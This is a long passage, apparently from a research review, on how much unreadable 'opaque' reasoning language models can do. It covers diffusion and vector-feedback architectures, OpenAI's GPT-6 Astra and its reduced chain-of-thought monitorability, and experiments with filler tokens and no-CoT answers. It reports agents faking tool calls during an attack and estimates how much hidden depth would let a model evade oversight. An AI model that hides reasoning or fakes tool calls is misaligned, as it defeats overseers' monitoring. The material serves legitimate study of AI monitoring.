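The table shows DiffusionGemma as 28.6 times as deep as Gemma 4, although 48 unreadable steps should in theory make it roughly 48 times as deep. Much of the difference is probably because Gemma's figure includes sorting 256,000 tokens, whereas each revision step processes only the 256 on the canvas. The two figures for DiffusionGemma imply about 12,400 levels per step plus a fixed 11,100. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make it about eight to ten times as deep as Gemma.

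Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain anything that people can't read. At every step they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In 800 conversations, more than 85% of the tokens they kept, even in the first steps, were identical or similar to a token at the same or a nearby position in the finished text. The vectors seem to contain mostly guesses about the answer.

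The model sometimes reasons in ways that the finished text doesn't show. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, replacing the digit 3 with the word "Gold" whenever it came last in a number. In some runs the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. The 3 was visible in the intermediate steps but not in the answer.

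On standard tests, monitors could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma's. But the answers ran over many canvases, and between canvases the model has to rely on its finished text like any other language model. Engels and colleagues say that their case that the vectors are readable isn't conclusive, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make such vectors harder to interpret.

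Sheffield and colleagues count the vectors as unreadable, because pre-training on human writing gives no meaning to a mixture of tokens. They doubt that interpretability methods can replace a readable chain of thought and expect these methods to work less well on larger models. By contrast, they treat diffusion models as shallow if the models pass only ordinary tokens between steps, though they suspect that this intermediate text would also be hard to follow.

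### Models that feed their vectors back

COCONUT, a method from Meta, replaces some of the written chain of thought with vectors by feeding the last layer's output vector straight back into the first layer as the next input. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one forward pass by the number of these steps. They do the same for a model that reasons in invented tokens unrelated to human language. They also discuss an alternative definition under which any narrow enough channel would count as a bottleneck. Invented tokens would then not add to the depth, even though nobody could read them.

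Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine both routes. Their model writes ordinary text, but each new token enters the first layer together with the last layer's vector from the previous token. If e is the token's vector and h is the vector fed back, the input is

W₁h ⊙ σ(W₂e),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of the old vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

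Wang and colleagues state that their full-bandwidth design does not increase the order of growth of serial depth during generation, while Sheffield and colleagues count it among the designs that increase depth most. Both are right, because the first claim is about total depth and the second is about opaque depth, the longest chain of layers that does not pass through a readable token. Over 1,000 tokens, an ordinary 40-layer model and a full-bandwidth one both have a total depth of about 40,000 layers. The ordinary model's chain passes through a readable token every 40 layers, so its opaque depth is 40 layers. The full-bandwidth model's chain can run entirely through vectors, which raises its opaque depth to about 40,000.

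The model probably uses far less than that. Running the feedback token by token would make training very slow, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by putting the whole text through the model several times. Each pass uses the vectors from the pass before, shifted by one token. After k passes, information fed back from one position can reach inputs at most k − 1 tokens later. With their 1-billion-parameter model, the vectors and the prediction error barely changed after the third pass.

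Three forward passes in sequence therefore come close to reproducing a chain that could in principle contain thousands of passes. Sheffield and colleagues accept any circuit whose differences from the model don't materially change its outputs, so one could argue that the model's opaque depth is about three times that of an ordinary pass. But Wang and colleagues measured the settling on existing text, and when a model writes its own text, small differences between vectors can change which token it samples. Reinforcement learning on long problems might also teach a model to use longer chains. The feedback already often leads to shorter written reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning happens in the vectors instead.

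Xiong and colleagues widen the feedback further. A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a small network, and in their design each part can read the previous token's results from its own depth and every greater depth. Accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0% in their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. However, a version in which each part reads only its own depth and the next three kept about 90% of the reduction in prediction error. On its own, this narrower feedback would lengthen the chain by four parts, or two layers, per token. The benefit so far therefore seems to come mainly from a slightly more processed view of the previous token rather than from long hidden reasoning. Training also used only two passes, so the model had little opportunity to learn longer reasoning.

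Serial depth can also fail to reflect a change that matters for oversight. If many deep recurrent models began exchanging vectors instead of text, the longest serial chain might hardly grow, but much more computation would take place between readable outputs. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking both depth and the total number of operations in any group of models that communicate in a form people can't read.

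### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

The Information's report on Astra, as Arike summarises it, describes a design similar to Huginn's. According to Kahn, OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping, which would imply that Astra does loop. But Pachocki doesn't mention looping in the written statement that Arike quotes. He says there that the depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. He also promised more details about Astra's design. Sheffield and colleagues, in a paper that updates a blog post of 10 September, still attribute the looping to "some reporting".

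Part of the alarm came from confusing different designs. Alexander (2026), in *The Specter Of Neuralese*, recalls that the scenario *AI 2027* imagined models that send their thoughts back to the first layer as vectors instead of writing them down. That design is closer to COCONUT than to a model that loops a few times before each token. Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer, but a model of the kind Arike describes can still write a full chain of thought, using more computation for each token.

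If OpenAI measured the longest unreadable path through a whole answer, the ratio rules out the most extreme designs, because feeding vectors back throughout an answer would give Astra hundreds or thousands of times GPT-4's opaque depth. But if OpenAI measured the depth of producing one token, the ratio is also compatible with vector feedback, with stored results shared between loops, and with a model that has no loops.

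Arike guesses that Astra has three or four loops, reasoning that without looping it would probably be somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. A model with half of GPT-4's depth would reach twice GPT-4's depth by running all its layers four times, or by running half of them seven times and the rest once. The depth ratio alone therefore does little to narrow down the number of loops.

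Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may also understate the increase in depth over its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. If depth had grown by 22% per year, as they project for standard transformers, it would have doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, but in open models it hardly grew over that period. A doubling since GPT-4 could therefore reflect either ordinary scaling or a sudden jump.

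Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, pointed out that the ratio would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI has set low for now. Making a standard transformer deeper takes more training, whereas a looped one might need only a new setting or a little fine-tuning. Greenblatt asked three questions that can't be answered from the ratio: whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth with better results, whether its hidden reasoning was above trend, and whether the design makes it natural to add far more loops in future models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

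Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised the more basic objection that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Experts in circuit complexity had told him this, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike takes this to mean hundreds of layers, in which case the objection would apply to many ordinary transformers as well as looped ones.

Fabien Roger, also a safety researcher, proposed a much looser threshold, under which a model relies primarily on text if no unreadable path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger put one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. The formula for NLS depth gives about 8,000 levels for GPT-3, which would allow only 12 loops. Any such threshold must specify how to count serial operations before a company can comply with it.

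How much depth is dangerous also depends on what a model would use it for. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents faked some of their tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Arike concludes that evading oversight may take less hidden reasoning than forming a complete secret plan, because a model that can fake tool calls could use them to hide further reasoning. Arike thinks twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to work out a robust way of doing this, but 10 or 20 times might be. These estimates are guesses, and extra loops may help a model less than the same number of new layers.

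There is less doubt that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Mint's *Caution* (2026), an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, notes that the company said its ability to monitor the model had "decreased". The cause is disputed. Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to reasons other than architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

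## Which tasks prove to be limited by serial depth in training experiments

Small models trained on artificial tasks give a cleaner test of depth than Astra can, because researchers choose the number of layers and the number of dependent steps in the task. If depth limits a model, it answers almost perfectly up to some input length and fails beyond it, and each added layer raises that length. Several experiments have found this pattern. In others, models fail at every depth tested, which suggests that the problem is training rather than depth.

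### Answers with and without intermediate steps

Li and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on four kinds of task, training each model on 64 million examples. Theorists believe that three of the tasks need depth: composing permutations of five objects, evaluating a circuit, and iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, includes parity and needs only constant depth.

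Some models learned from the final answer alone. Others learned to write out the partial results and read them back, as in a chain of thought. A third group was trained with the partial results as hints, which the models had to predict at the matching points in the input without being able to read their predictions back. Hints give a model much the same information as a chain of thought without the extra serial steps, so comparing hints with a chain of thought tests depth better than comparing a chain of thought with a bare answer.

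The table shows accuracy after training on final answers alone. The deepest models had 12 layers, or 3 for parity.

| Task | Input | 1 layer | Deepest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 3 permutations | 72% | 100% |
| Permutations | 6 permutations | 20% | 21% |
| Iterated squaring | length 6 | 19% | 52% |
| Iterated squaring | length 126 | 12% | 11% |
| Circuit evaluation | 15 gates | 66% | 100% |
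| Circuit evaluation | 63 gates | 62% | 66% |
| Parity | 7 bits | 51% | 100% |
| Parity | 15 bits | 50% | 50% |

The experimental results match the theory's predictions. Models using a chain of thought solved the three serial tasks once they had more than a few layers. Models given hints did worse, especially shallow ones, and only the chain of thought worked well on permutations.

The answer-only results are much weaker evidence of a depth limit. Parity needs little depth, yet the models scored at chance on 15 bits. They also scored at chance when adding seven numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7. On six permutations, the 2-layer and 12-layer models both scored about 20%, the chance rate for picking one number out of five. If depth were the only limit, the 12-layer models should have stayed above chance on longer inputs than the 2-layer models did.

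The circuit results suggest that a limit for long inputs may be a poor guide to performance on short ones. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so no transformer of fixed depth is likely to solve it at every length, but models with 6 and 12 layers scored 100% on circuits of 15 gates. The circuits were also random, while hardness results concern the hardest circuits. If each gate takes its inputs at random from earlier gates, a path traced back from the 63rd gate passes through only about five gates on average, although the longest path has more.

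The version of iterated squaring that Li and colleagues tested has a parallel shortcut. Cryptographers conjecture that nobody can do iterated squaring much faster than one squaring at a time when the modulus (the number to divide by) is the product of two large secret primes. Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly meet the conjecture's conditions. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and r isn't a multiple of p, then r to the power p − 1 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by p. Squaring r 126 times raises it to the power 2¹²⁶, but the theorem lets a computer first reduce that exponent to a number below p − 1. The whole calculation then takes fewer than 30 multiplications in sequence.

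A model can also get some answers right on this task without much computation. If the prime is 2, 3, 5, 17 or 257, every number that isn't a multiple of it reaches 1 after at most eight squarings and stays there. A model that has memorised these cases gets some answers right for chains of any length, so an accuracy of 11% doesn't mean it can carry out a long chain of squarings.

### Permutations with a training curriculum

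Later work changed how to interpret the permutation result. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with 60 of the 120 permutations, models had to output the combined permutation after every step. Training directly on long sequences failed. The models learned only when training started with sequences of two permutations and repeatedly doubled the length. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that until a model gets the early positions right, the later ones mostly add noise to training.

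For each depth, they took the best of several runs and recorded the last position at which the model was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8,

where n is the number of permutations. On this line, a 12-layer model handles about 55 permutations. The 12-layer models that Li and colleagues trained on final answers were guessing at six. The curriculum may not explain the whole difference, because in the earlier experiment each permutation took up seven tokens and the models had to handle all 120 permutations. But 12 layers were probably enough for six permutations, and training failed to find the solution.

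The trained models also did better than the construction in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, which needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers to compose n permutations. The construction can compose only two permutations with 12 layers and 16 with 24, whereas the fitted line gives about 313 for 24 layers. The construction needs slightly fewer extra layers each time the number of permutations doubles, so it would eventually overtake the trained models, but only at about 67 million permutations if the fitted line continued that far. Using the proof to estimate what a 12-layer model can do without writing out its steps would therefore give a figure that is much too low.

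### Following a chain of look-ups

Sanford and colleagues tested a task that appears to need one step for every look-up. Given a string of letters, the model takes the last letter, finds its most recent earlier occurrence and reads the letter that follows. It then repeats the look-up starting from the letter it just read. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so the answer after one look-up is *b*. The previous occurrence of *b* is followed by *c*, so the answer after two is *c*.

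A transformer can shorten this chain with the same doubling trick as for graph connectivity. It combines single look-ups into jumps of two, then four, and so on. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k look-ups, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

They then trained models with 2 to 6 layers on strings of 100 tokens drawn from four letters, with up to 16 look-ups. Four layers were enough for 4 look-ups, five for 8 and six for 16, which matches the formula exactly. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate jumps in the proof, so the models seem to have learned the same method. Each model was trained on a mixture of short and long chains, which may have helped as a curriculum would.

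Of these experiments, this one has the closest match between theory and training. It also shows that a task's description can mislead readers about its serial depth. Someone who counted 16 look-ups as 16 serial steps would wrongly conclude that a six-layer model couldn't do them without writing down intermediate steps.

### Shortcuts that fail on unusual inputs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) found that shallow transformers learn to imitate many finite automata, the machines that recognise regular languages. The models learn shortcuts that process the symbols in parallel rather than one at a time. A shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length always exists. Constant depth is enough if the automaton is "solvable", which roughly means that it can be built from simple counters and memory cells. Parity is solvable because it needs only a counter that alternates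 between 0 and 1, but composing permutations of five objects is not solvable.

The paper calls these learned shortcuts statistically brittle. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) says that they work at the lengths used in training but fail at longer ones.

A model could learn parity by counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd. More than 99% of random 40-bit strings have between 11 and 29 1s, so training on them would include almost no examples with other counts. The model could score over 99% on a test with similar strings and still fail on a string with 35 1s. A high score on random inputs therefore doesn't show that the model has a method that always works.

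The 2022 paper also found a remedy, which is to have the model write out the states as it goes and encourage it during training to attend to recent tokens. The model then learns to work through the automaton step by step.

### Filler tokens add room but no depth

A chain of thought gives a model more forward passes in sequence, but it also adds positions that attention can read. To separate these effects, researchers replace the written steps with filler tokens, also called pause tokens, such as a row of dots. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no results from the last layer back to the first. Filler tokens therefore give the model more parallel computation but no extra serial depth.

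Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM. The model receives a list of items, each made of a few digits, and has to output whether the list contains three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The items 152, 409 and 559 qualify, because their digits add up to 10, 10 and 20. A list of 12 items contains 220 possible triples.

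With 6 items, the model learned the task with or without filler tokens. With 12 items, it scored 100% with filler tokens and only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the model without them had trained for five times as many steps. In the solution that Pfau and colleagues designed, each filler token (a dot) adds up one pair of items in one layer and looks for a matching third item in the next. The answer token then checks whether any dot found a match. Going from 6 items to 12 requires more dots but no more layers.

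Results on 3SUM also show that a task can benefit from a chain of thought without being limited by depth. Models solved it perfectly both with written steps and with filler dots in their place. In a simpler task, matching pairs after reversing a transformation of the input, Pfau and colleagues measured accuracy of 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

Learning to use the dots was hard. Models trained on filler alone reached only about 71% on lists of 14 items. They also needed to train on written solutions whose steps can run in parallel. When the written solutions were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones, eight of nine training runs failed to transfer to the dots. The ninth reached over 95% on lists of 10 items but made little use of the dots, since it still scored 93% with only a tenth of them.

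*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) tested two-layer models on parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, using 20 to 300 bits. A two-layer threshold circuit can compute parity by checking whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on, then alternately adding and subtracting the results. With three 1s, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number is odd. In an ordinary language model, only the last token can attend to the whole input, so all these checks would have to happen there. Pause tokens added after the input can each do one check.

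Models trained only on the final answer did no better than guessing at any input length, even with pause tokens. When they were also given the results of the intermediate checks as labels, pause tokens helped considerably. An ordinary model without pause tokens had fallen to guessing by the time inputs reached 100 bits. A model whose tokens could all see the whole input stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with pause tokens did even better. These results aren't fully comparable, because the ordinary model had to be given different intermediate labels, the parity of the bits so far.

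London and Kanade conclude that the risk of models hiding reasoning in pause tokens is limited, because these tokens help only with parallel problems and because training text mostly contains step-by-step reasoning. The second reason depends on the training data, which a developer could change.

### Looped and recurrent models trained to track state

If shallow models fail at long permutation sequences because they lack depth, repeating their layers should help. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a preprint that promotes a different kind of model, tests transformers on all 120 permutations and counts a sequence as correct only if the model gets it exactly right. Ordinary models with two and six layers and a looped model with five loops each got at most 14.4% of sequences of 40 permutations right. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's line, where 40 permutations need about ten layers.

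A looped model with one loop per permutation got 68.2% of sequences of 40 permutations right. It had ample depth, so its remaining errors must have another cause. If those errors were equally likely at every step, the model would get about 38% of sequences of 100 right, but it got none. Although the extra loops gave it more depth on longer sequences, it hadn't learned a method that worked at those lengths.

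*Rotate the Loop* (2026) keeps the number of loops fixed and changes how the model carries its vectors from one loop to the next. The standard design scales each number in the vector separately, while the new one also rotates numbers together. With Merrill and Sabharwal's curriculum and 32 loops, accuracy on the last token rose from 69.2% to 89.4% for the set of 60 permutations (each figure averaged over ten training runs) and from 53.1% to 80.8% for all 120. Two models with the same number of loops can therefore use very different amounts of their depth. Both designs improved further when run for extra loops after training.

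A looped model may not learn a shallow shortcut even when one exists. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a single pilot run with the eight symmetries of a square, which form a solvable group. The number of correct positions grew by about one per loop, as if the model were working through the sequence one symbol at a time. The paper excludes this run from its main evidence because the model never became accurate enough to move on to longer sequences.

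Feeding results from later layers back to the first layer has also given mixed results. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), an ordinary transformer did no better than chance on sequences of more than eight permutations, even after eight times the usual training. A model with feedback, which learned from that transformer's internal vectors, solved sequences of up to 12 permutations and half of those with 16. It failed on sequences longer than those used in training, although its longest possible chain of serial steps grows with every token. Training with a teacher of limited depth didn't teach the model to use an unlimited chain.

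Architectures with a suitable order of computation built in have done better on long sequences. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) trained a model that combines chunks of the input in a tree, using sequences of 4 to 18 permutations. In tests on sequences of up to 180, the model still made few errors at lengths far beyond those used in training. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) reports that a recurrent design with a nonlinear memory update solves the 60-permutation task with one or two layers, while attention and simpler recurrent layers need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Even with so few layers, the recurrent design's serial depth isn't small, because the chain of memory updates grows with the sequence.

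### What small models cannot show about large ones

The models in these experiments were small, and most learned a single task from millions of perfectly labelled examples. A large language model learns from text that rarely contains such examples, and it needs some of its layers to interpret words and recall facts. It may therefore manage fewer steps than a small single-task model with the same number of layers. But it also has far wider vectors and many more attention heads, which might let it do more in each layer.

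Permutation tasks also omit much of what tracking a situation in text involves. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that the permutation task has a fixed set of slots and exact updates, while stories and programs keep introducing new people, events and variables. The amount to remember can grow with the text, so a model might fail because it lacks memory rather than depth.

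For monitoring, the cause of a failure matters more than the failure itself. Training can't make up for a lack of depth, but a model that has enough depth and hasn't found a solution may find one after a change in training, as Merrill and Sabharwal's models did with a curriculum. Experiments with small models can reveal such cases, but they can't show which solutions a much larger model has already found.

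### Theory and training compared by task

| Task | What theory predicts | What happened in training | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A fixed number of layers is enough if precision grows with log n | Models learned from final answers at 7 bits but not at 15 (Li and colleagues) or at 20 to 300 (London and Kanade); hints helped | Training doesn't find the shallow solution |
| Permutation composition | Layers must grow with log n, if TC0 is smaller than NC1 | 4.8 more layers per doubling (Merrill and Sabharwal); guessing at six permutations without a curriculum (Li and colleagues) | Training needs a curriculum; on short inputs, trained models beat the construction in the proof |
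| Iterated squaring | About one step per squaring, if the modulus has secret factors | At most 57% at length 6 and 13% at length 126 (Li and colleagues) | The modulus was prime, which allows a shortcut, but models didn't master the task |
| Graph connectivity | Layers growing with log n are enough and probably necessary | Merrill and Sabharwal and Sanford and colleagues proved results but trained no models on it | Unknown; multi-step lookup is the nearest task they trained |
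| Multi-step lookup | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k look-ups | Six layers handled 16 look-ups, five handled 8 (Sanford and colleagues) | No gap at the lengths tested |
| Planning | The hardest cases are inherently serial | A deeper network beat a much wider one at simulated walking (Liu and colleagues) | The result doesn't show how many serial steps walking needs |

Multi-step lookup resembles graph connectivity in which every point has only one outgoing link. In a general graph the route can branch, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a huge number of blank tokens to keep track of the possible routes. It was hard to train models to use filler tokens for 3SUM, so even a model with enough layers might well fail to learn this construction.

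## Tests of frontier models that must answer without chain of thought

Researchers have to test a frontier model directly to find out which solutions it has learned. They give it questions that take people time to work out, make it answer immediately, and look for where it starts to fail.

### How *Think Fast* measures a time horizon

The broadest test of this kind is *Think Fast*, which Gould, Ward and colleagues published in June 2026. It tests frontier models without chain of thought on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks' subjects include school and competition mathematics, chess, crosswords, Sudoku, programming and spotting sabotage by other AI agents.

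Each question has an estimate of how long a person would need for it. The scores are corrected for guessing, so on a test with four choices, where random picks would score 25%, a score of 62.5% counts as 50%. Gould and colleagues then fit a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the share of questions the model gets right, t is the human time, and b sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the share is exactly 50%, so h is the model's 50% no-CoT time horizon. These curves can be quite flat. With b = 0.55, success falls only from 59% at half the horizon to 41% at twice the horizon.

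GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from before Astra, had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The horizon has doubled about once a year across successive frontier models.

Gould and colleagues also calculate a reasoning-token horizon, which measures the length of a question by the tokens of written reasoning it takes instead of by human time. For GPT-5.5 it is more than 1,500 tokens. Writing 1,500 tokens takes 1,500 forward passes in sequence, which GPT-5.5 can often do without. But written reasoning contains a lot of repetition and checking, and some of it covers separate parts of a problem that a model could work on at the same time, so token counts, like human time, don't measure the number of dependent steps.

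A model that answers without a chain of thought also doesn't always answer in one forward pass. A one-token answer takes a single pass, so the result bears directly on opaque serial depth. But when the answer is a computer program, the model can build on the lines it has already written. Some of the benchmarks require long answers like this, so the main estimates use only the short-answer ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and the saturated benchmarks

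In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, 31 of which have short answers. Fitting the usual curve to those 31 gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far longer than the longest questions in the set take.

The interval is so wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. When a model answers every question correctly, the benchmark shows only that its limit is above the hardest question. But Astra solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles (a relative of Sudoku) and 31% of Sudoku puzzles, although people solve these faster than many of the questions it got right elsewhere. The curve fitted to these mixed results is nearly flat, falling from a 77% success rate on two-minute questions to 42% on eight-hour questions. On a curve that flat, raising the success rate from 50% to 55% would double the horizon.

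The researchers tried to correct the estimate in two ways. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They also left out every benchmark on which Astra's success hardly varied between questions, which gave 9 minutes. That figure is probably too low because this method excludes Astra's best results. Their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

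The first repair assumes that Astra does poorly on long questions, which is much of what it is meant to measure. Nobody has tested Astra on enough questions that take people several hours, and it might solve a fair share of them. The estimate also depends heavily on which imaginary benchmarks are added. It is 1.6 hours with a single benchmark of 32-hour questions, but 13 minutes with twenty benchmarks that start at one-hour questions.

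The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Astra also overlap, so the horizons alone don't prove that Astra is better. But both models answered the same questions, and comparing their scores directly does prove it. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. It scored 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 scored 1%, and 77% on competition mathematics, where GPT-5.5 scored 39%. Astra can clearly do much more without chain of thought, though the length of its horizon in minutes is not well established.

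A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Astra's results gave usable horizons for 16 individual benchmarks, ranging from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions whether it is committing sabotage. The median is two to three minutes.

### Multi-hop questions

How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to its serial depth, because the person may spend ten minutes on many small steps that don't depend on each other. Multi-hop questions are a better guide, since each fact is needed to find the next. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model first has to identify the singer, called the bridge entity, and then recall the singer's mother.

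Even two hops can be difficult. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads the birth years of three people, then reads that three more people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and must give the birth year of one of the second three. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Models of this size typically have around 30 layers, far more than two look-ups need, so they had enough depth but hadn't learned to use it.

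Models often fail to answer a two-hop question from memory even though they can answer both halves separately. According to earlier work reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the model often finds the bridge entity (the answer to the first half), but its higher layers don't use it. One likely reason is that the layers that store facts about the bridge entity come too early. If a model identifies a singer in layer 40 and its knowledge of singers' families is in layers 10 to 30, it can't go back to those layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a supporting experiment in which copying a vector from a late layer into an early one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

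Frontier models can now follow longer chains of steps. Another test in September 2026 used 24 multi-hop questions, most of them newly written so that the models couldn't have seen the answers. Several were versions of one question, in which the model had to identify a city from a description, recall the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The table shows how often Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly as the description of the city became less direct. Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts.

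| How the question describes the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, but with the river as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last step is the most informative. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so missing knowledge can't explain why its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to recall that fact first. A shortage of layers can explain the drop, because each later look-up then has to start in a later layer. However, this is only one question, and the longer wording may have caused some of the errors.

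A person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, well below Astra's estimated horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Long chains of facts from memory seem to be unusually hard for a model that can't write them down. Chains of look-ups aren't always so hard. On the N-Hop Lookup benchmark, Astra was perfect up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall. If all the links are in the prompt, a model can use the doubling trick, and by Sanford and colleagues' formula ten look-ups need only five layers.

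### Chained arithmetic and multiplication

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on two kinds of calculation without letting them write out any steps. One kind was a series of five to seven nested operations, in which each result feeds into the next, and the other was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The models saw ten solved examples first. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

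| Model | Nested operations | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 69.6% |

Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes a person a while, since it involves working out 16 products of single digits and adding them up. But none of the products depends on another, so a model can compute them in parallel. The answer also usually takes several tokens to write, so later digits get extra forward passes. Qwen3.5-397B is nearly perfect at multiplication but fails four out of five chains, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores about the same on both. If a benchmark mixed the two tasks and sorted the questions by how long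 they take people, the resulting time horizons would be a poor measure of how many steps these models can do in sequence.

The scores also depend on how the model is run. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% on multiplication through an online service and 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines. They therefore advise against using their results to rank models.

### Filler tokens and repeated prompts

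Pfau and colleagues reported in 2024 that filler tokens, which add parallel computation but no serial depth, did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common tests. More recent models do benefit from them, without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt found that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

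They ran similar tests on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, adding dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two facts and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Find a letter in the name of a place or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
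| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a short system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The equations form a chain. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, a model that has to find 3da − 79 must work out 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Surprisingly, filler helps most on this serial task.

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, which converts the vector in any layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. The intermediate values of the equations appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions in which to carry out the chain, without changing the chain's length. Perhaps fewer values then have to share one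 vector, but the experiments don't establish this.

The model does use what it computes at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored results at those positions for one set of equations with those for another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave exactly the answer to the other problem. The logit lens also showed that when DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts correctly, both facts were usually present in its vectors but their sum was missing.

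Extra computation doesn't fully explain the effect of filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that some, such as random numbers or the digits of pi, made the model worse at multiplication when it had seen no solved examples but better when it had seen ten. In one test without examples, filler still helped when they blocked the filler tokens from reading the question, so the model couldn't have been working on the question at those tokens. Some filler may simply shift the model's attention or put it into a different mode of answering.

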